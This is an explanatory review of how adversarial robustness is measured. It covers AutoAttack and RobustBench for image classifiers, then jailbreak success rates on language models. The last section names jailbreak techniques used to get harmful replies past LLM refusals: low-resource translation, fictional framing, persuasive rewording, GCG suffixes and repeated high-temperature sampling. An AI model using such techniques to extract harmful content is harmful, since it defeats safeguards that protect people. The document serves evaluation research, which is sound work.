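AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Once an attack has broken an image, the later attacks skip it. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right before any attack:

| Stage | Images attacked | Newly broken | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 90 | 35 | 55 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 55 | 6 | 49 |
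| FAB | 49 | 1 | 48 |
| Square Attack | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 48%. Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken saves time, especially since the fastest attack runs first, and it doesn't change the score.

Other ways of combining the same attacks' results would give higher figures. Suppose that each attack, run separately on all 90 images, would have left 55, 50, 51 and 60 of them correctly classified. A DEEPSEC-style average would give the classifier 54%, and using only the most effective attack would give it 50%. AutoAttack's figure is lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

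This ordering holds in general. Let *s*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) be 1 if the classifier is still right about image *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if not. For *n* images and *m* attacks,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_a(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_a(x) .$$

Robust accuracy can be reported as AutoAttack's score, the score under the best single attack, or the average over attacks. All three are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended scoring defenses image by image, as AutoAttack does.

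For a well-behaved model, the first attack may cause most of the misclassifications. In a short demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an adversarially trained model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of those 46, and the second attack added only one of the remaining 27.

### What changed when outsiders re-ran the tests

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent defense papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defenses with random components, using a version of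 AutoAttack that averages over random draws. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

These figures may understate the problem. They leave out defenses whose authors did not reply to requests or could not supply a model or code, and defenses that nobody can re-run are unlikely to be better tested than the rest.

The drops also changed the order of the defenses. Four examples on CIFAR-10, all with the same limit on the attacker, show how:

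| Defense | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

In the published numbers available in 2019, feature scattering and bilateral training each beat standard adversarial training by more than 10 points. Under the same attack, both do worse than standard adversarial training. The extra images gave a gain of about 15 points both in the published numbers and under the common attack. This is the best evidence that letting researchers choose their own tests holds a field back, because anyone deciding what to build on could not have told the real improvement from the other two.

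The results also show why AutoAttack needs four attacks. All except the DLR version of Auto-PGD did very badly on at least one model. The DLR version was never more than 12 points behind the most effective attack, while the cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind. Square Attack was rarely the strongest attack on colour images, but it was the strongest on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

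Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been run on four of the 13 defenses they studied, and that it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack can't directly test many of the others, such as defenses that detect and reject suspicious images.

### The rules of RobustBench

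RobustBench turns this one-off survey into a permanent leaderboard. Each ranking has a fixed threat model. One CIFAR-10 ranking uses the common limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. Croce and colleagues chose threat models that match the ones researchers use in training, because DEEPSEC had tested defenses against attacks they were never meant to stop.

To enter, a team must have a public paper describing its method and must share its checkpoint, the file that contains the trained model. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. A team may temporarily enter a score from its own AutoAttack run without sharing the checkpoint, but the organizers mark that entry as unverified and may remove it. With a team's permission, the organizers also publish its checkpoint in a collection called the Model Zoo, which gives anyone with a new attack dozens of models to test it on. Researchers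 previously tested new attacks mostly on the same two well-known defenses, and some attacks may have overfitted to them.

RobustBench also excludes three classes of model, and the exclusions closely match the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, and attacks that work without gradients are usually weaker.
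- Models with random components. Their answer to the same image can vary from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.
- Models that run an optimization loop each time they classify an image. Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

For all of these, a tester would need an attack built for each defense. The organizers write on the RobustBench website that such evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". They restricted the models so that they could standardize the attack.

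Outsiders can still contribute adaptive attacks. Next to the AutoAttack score, the leaderboard lists the "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, this figure was only 0.01 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. That suggests AutoAttack misses little on models of this kind, though the extra attacks came from the researchers who built those defenses, and they had no particular incentive to expose weaknesses in their own work.

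An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks. Croce and colleagues report that they did not do so often enough, so the site stopped giving a full picture of the field. A compulsory attack gives every entry at least one serious test, even if nobody else attacks it. The best-known column still depends on volunteers, as RobustML did, so a small gap between the two columns may only mean that few people have tried to break the defense.

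RobustBench's organizers promised to adopt better attacks, but AutoAttack is still the standard on the website. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a later automated attack that looks like the kind of improvement they promised to adopt. It gave lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defenses while using about a tenth as many steps. Changing the standard would make old scores incomparable with new ones unless someone re-ran every model. The stored checkpoints make this possible, but it would take a lot of computing.

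### A warning when AutoAttack may have failed

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that meets the benchmark's rules. The organizers learned this from k-Winners-Take-All, a defense by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the *k* strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the classifier's scores change abruptly, and the gradient at any point is almost useless for predicting the scores a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues designed it this way to defeat gradient-based attacks.

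One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. On their own, the most effective gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, while FAB failed on every image. Running Square Attack after the other three attacks lowered the combined robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

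An attack that does not use gradients should not do better than attacks that do, so the strength of Square Attack was a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. RobustBench flags the entry, and the organizers run further attacks and invite others to do so. When they published the rule, only the model by Xiao and colleagues was flagged.

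Even 7.40% may overstate the defense's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network that used the same defense and that Xiao and colleagues had claimed was 50.0% accurate under attack. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Figures from different networks are not directly comparable, but this result makes it doubtful that the defense adds any robustness.

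The harm done by AutoAttack's error depends on how the score is used. As an estimate of robustness, 18.50% was more than double what it should have been. But it removed about three quarters of the known exaggeration in the published figure, without anyone having to study the defense. The error also didn't affect the model's rank, which was 41st of the 44 CIFAR-10 models listed in *AutoAttack*, the code release by Croce and Hein (2020). A score of 7.40% would have left it 41st, because the three models below it all scored under 2%.

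The flag detects only one kind of failure, in which gradient-based attacks do badly and random search does better. If a defense stopped all four attacks, AutoAttack would give it a high score and no warning. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an informal rule, that someone can always build such a defense.

### What the exclusions cost

Croce and colleagues prioritized reliable scores over including every kind of defense. They accept that excluding some defenses may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

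The record mostly supports RobustBench's rules. Defenses that break them have usually made attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, as seven of the nine ICLR defenses did. If RobustBench had admitted such defenses with their AutoAttack scores, some would probably have ranked near the top only because they masked gradients. Researchers would then have wasted time building on them, as they might have with feature scattering.

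The rule against randomness is harder to defend, because randomness can help. Some defenses add random noise to the image many times and take a vote, which allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge their value. Croce and Hein had also concluded that AutoAttack's version for random models was suitable for testing randomized defenses. Croce and colleagues still exclude these defenses from RobustBench, citing evidence from Tramèr and colleagues that averaging over random draws is not always enough. One defense they studied added random noise to each image and checked whether the class scores shifted suspiciously. When its creators tried an attack that averaged over the noise, it had little success. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector every time, but only after they also changed the attack's goal, making the altered image's scores match those of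 an ordinary image from another class.

A leaderboard with these rules ranks only the models that a standard attack can test, so the fact that adversarial training holds all the top places is not evidence that the excluded ideas are bad. The rules may also discourage work on those ideas, because defenses that use them cannot be ranked.

The exclusions also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because researchers who propose a random defense, a detector or a model with an optimization loop must still test it themselves or hope that an outsider will. These defenses are the hardest to attack properly, and they include many of those whose authors' own tests had proved unreliable.

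## Whether results on image classifiers accumulated

If a shared attack makes results cumulative, the effect should be easiest to see in RobustBench's main ranking, which covers CIFAR-10 models with perturbations limited to 8/255. The organizers ran AutoAttack even on models that predate it, so the scores of models from 2018 and 2024 are comparable.

### The record since 2018

RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The current leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. These are the main records in between:

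| Published | What was new | Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | A much larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
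| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic network. Accuracy on unattacked images rose along with robust accuracy, so the later models did not become more robust by getting more ordinary images wrong.

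Training data made a large difference. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists two models from the same research group with the same 70-layer network. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone scored 57.14%, and the one trained with external images scored 65.87%. Researchers then replaced the external images with synthetic ones from image generators. With the same network, a million synthetic images gave 64.20% in 2021, and 50 million from a better generator gave 70.69% in 2023.

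The quality of synthetic images also matters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million of them into ten groups by how closely they resembled real CIFAR-10 images, then trained a small network on each group together with the real training set. Robust accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the best and worst groups.

Larger networks helped as well. Among three models trained on the same 100 million synthetic images, a small 18-layer network scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%. But returns diminished. In another series, going from 70 to 106 layers added only 0.38 points.

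The effect of better training methods is clearest among models that share the 2018 network and use no added images. Their best score rose from 44.04% to 58.04% by 2022. The 2024 models in this group score slightly lower, so recent records have depended on more data and larger networks.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the current leader, also studied how much further this approach could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's score from its size and training data. They found that earlier record holders had used computing power inefficiently. A model with a better balance of size and training data beat the previous record with about 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running.

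The same formulas predicted that robust accuracy would rise more and more slowly and level off at about 90%. To understand this limit, Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test in which people classified attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer showed their original class.

This result undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter the correct label. If the estimate is right, a perfect score is not a sensible target, and the leading model, which is 26 points short of 100%, is only about 16 points short of the realistic maximum. The estimate rests on a small human test and on extrapolating a curve well beyond any model trained so far.

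No later model has taken the lead. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models in this ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024. The lack of a new leader fits the prediction that further scaling would be impractical, but researchers may also have moved on to other problems or stopped submitting models.

### Which ideas deserve the credit

RobustBench ranks finished models, but researchers usually want to know which method to build on. *FastAT Benchmark* argues that they can't learn this from the ranking, because the top entries differ in network, training budget and data all at once. It also warns that hundreds of millions of synthetic images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores, citing a 2025 paper by its own first author. The four-point effect of image quality may arise because more realistic images teach a model more, because they are closer to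 the test set, or both.

To isolate the effect of the method, *FastAT Benchmark* trained the same 18-layer network with more than 20 versions of adversarial training. Each version used CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, with no added images, and was run three times from different random starting points. Most were "fast" methods, which compute training attacks in a single gradient step to save time.

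The five best methods scored between 49.73% and 50.49% under AutoAttack. The highest score came from ordinary multi-step adversarial training with weight averaging, a standard technique that averages the network's parameters over the course of training. Without weight averaging, the same method scored 44.33%. The technique therefore added about six points, nearly as much as the record rose from 2021 to 2024. Researchers who combined weight averaging with a new idea could easily credit the new idea with the gain.

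Ranking single models can also hide how much a method's results vary between runs. One method averaged 32.46% over repeated runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly and others went well. A team could submit its best run to a leaderboard, and readers would not know how unreliable the method was.

This criticism is about which methods deserve credit for the improvement, not whether the models improved. RobustBench also publishes each entry's network and its use of extra data, which makes the matched comparisons above possible. *FastAT Benchmark* is itself a shared benchmark, with the same attack as RobustBench and stricter rules on training. It shows that RobustBench standardized too little to settle which methods deserve the credit.

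A harder problem is that some apparent gains were not real. Three entries on RobustBench add a component to a model that was already on the leaderboard:

| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, after further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on the March 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

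MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals after training, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to improve the original model's accuracy by one to five points. Further attacks reduced the accuracy of all three modified models below that of the originals. The attacks on MeanSparse used a smooth approximation of the added component to compute gradients, while altered images computed on the original model were enough against the neural ODE.

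RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known score, so these failures did not change which model ranked first. But Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and named MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. When new records are only a few points above old ones, a two-point error in the standard attack can change which idea seems to have worked.

Smaller errors are probably common. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a combination of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one breaks the most new images per step of computation. Without tuning to individual defenses, the resulting combinations lowered the best known scores of 29 of the 45 leading RobustBench models tested.

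### One size of change

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to measuring robustness at a single limit such as 8/255. They prefer a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the attacker's limit grows. For *n* test images, let *d*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image *x*. The curve is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{x : d(x) > \varepsilon\}\bigr| ,$$

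which is the share of images that no change of size ε or less can break. Two models' curves can cross, so the more robust model at one limit may be the less robust one at another. In practice an attack finds only an upper bound on *d*(*x*), so the measured curve, like any score under attack, may be too high.

The tests covered 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. Varying the limit on the overall size of the change to an image moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 models at least five places in the ranking. Varying the limit on the change to each pixel value moved all 10 ImageNet models at least two places.

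But the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 is also fairly stable in their data. Scionis and colleagues propose a score based on the area under the whole curve. For the limit on each pixel value, this score orders the 20 CIFAR-10 models almost exactly as AutoAttack does at 8/255. Apart from ties, only the top five change places. At 8/255 itself, their own combination of attacks never brought a model's accuracy more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's figure, which is good evidence that AutoAttack misses little on these models. However, both sets of attacks include versions of Auto-PGD, so they might miss the same weaknesses.

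Changing the kind of limit matters more than changing its size. The model with the best curve under a limit on each pixel value ranked 16th of 20 under a limit on the overall size of the change, and 13th under a limit on the number of altered pixels. This reversal means that much of the progress is specific to the threat model that researchers trained for. The original gains could still be real, since the other two tests favour models trained for those limits.

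Natural disturbances can also reverse a ranking. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many types of disturbance. They also defend the narrow threat model because models that resist small changes have proved useful for other purposes, such as adapting a model to new tasks and interpreting how it works.

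### Detectable attacks and larger images

A different objection is that AutoAttack is unrealistic because its changes to images are easy to detect. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a simple detector on the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in each image. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and went undetected.

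On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image, but the detector caught all of the altered images. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, two older attacks that look for the smallest possible change, also fooled the classifier every time, and the detector missed 53% of DeepFool's images and 43% of Carlini-Wagner's. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that one can infer little about practical applications from scores on small images, and that a test as strong as AutoAttack may hold back useful defenses.

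Their experiment doesn't show that a defender could rely on the detector. They attacked a network without robust training, which much smaller changes would have fooled. AutoAttack doesn't need to make its changes smaller than the limit, because RobustBench measures only whether a successful change exists within it. No attacker tried to fool the detector and the classifier together, and Tramèr and colleagues had already broken several defenses that relied on detection. The success of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner suggests that many harmful changes would pass this detector.

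The point about image size has more support. RobustBench ranks models separately on full-size ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 4/255. Croce and colleagues list a rise from 29.22% for a 2019 model to 59.68% for the leader, so progress was not confined to small images. The general strategy of adversarial training carried over to ImageNet, but the best choice of network changed. WideResNets hold the top places on CIFAR-10, whereas the two best ImageNet models are transformers, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another. A modified WideResNet design that ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 ranks 17th on ImageNet.

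### Progress without a shared attack

The score history is some evidence that progress doesn't require a standard attack. Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points between 2018 and 2024, and 15.5 of those points came by the end of 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Each group was still choosing its own tests when researchers developed adversarial training and found that extra data improves robustness.

The field could make progress without a common attack, but until AutoAttack allowed a common comparison, researchers could not reliably tell which papers contained advances and which contained failures such as feature scattering. They already shared CIFAR-10 and the perturbation limit of 8/255, and without these even the comparison with AutoAttack would have been difficult.

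Certified defenses avoid the need for a common attack altogether, because they prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
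2. Classify every copy and answer with the most common class.
3. Use the votes to calculate a value *p* that the winning class's true share of votes almost certainly exceeds.

If *p* is above one half, no change of overall size smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7%, for example, *R* is 0.5. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet, apart from a small chance of sampling error that the tester chooses in advance.

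Certified results can accumulate across papers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for image changes with an overall size of up to 0.5. Three years later, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) certified 71% at the same limit by using an image generator to remove noise before classification. Readers can compare the two figures without considering how hard anyone tried to break the models, and no future attack can lower either figure.

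This is the clearest case of measurable progress without a shared attack, but the progress still depended on other shared parts of a benchmark, namely the dataset, the kind of limit and the measure of success. Neither paper needed a standard attack because both used proofs instead.

The proofs also cover smaller changes than the leaderboard allows. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an overall change of about 1.74, more than three times the limit in those ImageNet results. RobustBench includes one model with a proven score at 8/255, obtained by a different method. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The 2024 leader scores far higher under attack, but nobody has proved an accuracy close to that score.

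Papers that break defenses also add to knowledge. Athalye and colleagues explained why whole groups of defenses had seemed to work. Later researchers could use that explanation without comparing scores, and RobustBench's exclusions reflect it. However, attack papers are better for ruling out ideas than for measuring gradual improvement, and would not have shown that a better image generator added another four points.

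### A small problem that is still open

Despite this progress, the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change them by up to 8/255. The images are tiny and show only ten kinds of object, and Bunzel notes that the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of them right without an attack. On ImageNet, the best model in the ranking fails on about 40% of images with changes of up to 4/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats adversarial examples as an unsolved problem, as its title indicates.

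The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues explains only part of the remaining gap. Even if one attacked image in ten no longer has a clear correct answer, the leading model fails on many images that people can still recognize. The group's scaling laws suggest that more data and larger networks alone will not close the gap with a practical amount of compute, so further progress probably needs a new idea.

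RobustBench's leaderboard is not well suited to recognizing advances that rely on randomness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a model with random components that reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit without any adversarial training, almost three points above the leaderboard's top model. The figure comes from AutoAttack's version for random models, which RobustBench does not consider reliable enough to rank them. An attack designed for this model is needed to show whether it really beats the record.

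## Why attack success rates on language models seldom compare

Researchers can trace the progress of image classifiers because every image has a correct label and anyone can re-run the stored models. Research on language models often lacks both advantages. A judge has to decide whether an attack worked, the tester decides how many attempts the attacker gets, and the strongest models belong to companies that can change them at any time. Two attack success rates can therefore differ even when the attacks are equally good.

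### How the judge and the number of attempts enter the score

Suppose a tester has *n* harmful requests and allows up to *K* attempts at each. Let *y*<sub>it</sub> be the model's reply to attempt *t* at request *q*<sub>i</sub>, and let *J*(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>it</sub>) be 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if not. Nguyen and colleagues write a common form of the ASR as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K\,\bigr] ,$$

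which is the share of requests for which at least one reply satisfied the judge. An ASR reported without *J* and *K* is as incomplete as a robust accuracy reported without the limit on the attacker's changes.

Extra attempts raise the score even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

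$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 60% for 90. Two teams could run the same attack on the same model and report success rates of 1% and 60% because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

A model may comply with some harmful requests more often than others, so the effect of extra attempts also depends on how its failures are spread across requests. Suppose two models each give harmful help in 20% of single replies. Model A always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, while model B complies with every request a fifth of the time. After 49 attempts at each request, the attack success rate is still 20% for model A but almost 100% for model B.

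Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, when they varied the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. This happened because many requests that almost never succeeded at low temperatures had a small chance of succeeding at higher ones.

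### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge and the attempts matter in practice. They ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small models that anyone can download: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Every attack used the same 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. Three judges scored the results:

- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
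- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies, gives each reply a risk score.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, follows the scoring instructions that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) published in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A reply must not refuse, and it must be specific and convincing.

The table gives success rates for four of the eight attacks and for the unaltered requests. Each rate is the share of successes in 150 cases (the 50 requests on each of the three models).

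| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second language model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge, where it did worse than no attack. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but the reply doesn't help the attacker. The judges also differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted far more translation attacks as successes than the Qwen3 judge did, but it counted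 none of the attacks that used fictional scenarios.

Changing the search can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five replies per request, rewriting scored 16% and fictional scenarios scored 66%. Rewriting also went from five searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

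In another test, Llama 2 received each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no attack. With a single reply per request, all three judges had reported an ASR of 0%. With 100 replies, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the Qwen3 judge 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, although some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent.

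Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to measure random variation, and they did not check the judge, Qwen3-30B, against independent human labels. The same model also helped carry out two of the attacks, including persuasive rewording, which it scored highest. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 96.0% against 2.7%, but some of the closer rankings may be unreliable.

An attack's success rate also varies with its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that encodes the request, using 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests. On the model Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one combination. A paper could therefore correctly report 16%, 81% or 100% for the same attack. Maple and colleagues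 recommend reporting all three.

The 100% figure combines attacks the way AutoAttack's score does. But trying 36 combinations gives the attacker 36 attempts, so comparing this figure with the success rate of an attack that had only one attempt would be unfair.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires the quantities being estimated to be comparable, and measurement validity requires each ASR to estimate its quantity accurately. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

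Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks and reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own, which varies the settings a model uses to generate replies, and 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request. For each request, their attack collected eight replies under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while GCG got one reply. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives at least one success 98% of the time. Because the two figures measure success over such different numbers of attempts, they don't show which attack is better.

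Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at a high temperature and measured an attack success rate of 83%. Chu and colleagues also allowed about 50 attempts in a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, where the best reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that anyone who proposes a jailbreak with many attempts should first show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

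The choice of requests can make an attack success rate (ASR) an invalid measure. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Many were not harmful, such as one about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited the ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure to enforce the policy.

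Validity can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate when each request gets one reply. Let *TPR* be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *FPR* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected ASR is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) .$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but their ASRs differ by 14 points:

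| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge mistakes for successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Testers who know the judge's error rates on each system can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

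This gives 50% for both systems. But it requires human labels for replies from each system, and jailbreak papers rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

Judges can even disagree about which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

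### What HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT fixed

Three benchmarks published in 2024 standardize parts of this procedure: *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues), *StrongREJECT* (Souly and colleagues) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues). *HarmBench* found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Papers also differed in how long they let a model's reply run, and this alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

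| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 | 100 | 313 |
| Attacks | Code for 18 methods | Any attack; the inputs go into a public archive | Any attack |
| Judge | A fine-tuned model for most requests | Llama 3 70B with set instructions | Set instructions for a large model, or a small fine-tuned one |
| What counts as success | A clear attempt to comply, even a faulty one | Specific harmful content | A score from 0 to 1 for specific, convincing help |
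| Left open | Which settings of an attack to report | Attack code, settings and number of attempts | Attack code, settings and number of attempts |

HarmBench fixes more of the evaluation than the other benchmarks do, and most of its 18 methods are fixed attack procedures. Mazeika and colleagues used these methods to test 33 models. No attack worked on all of them, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. They also found no link between size and robustness within each family of models, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Papers with nine different setups could not have settled whether there was such a link.

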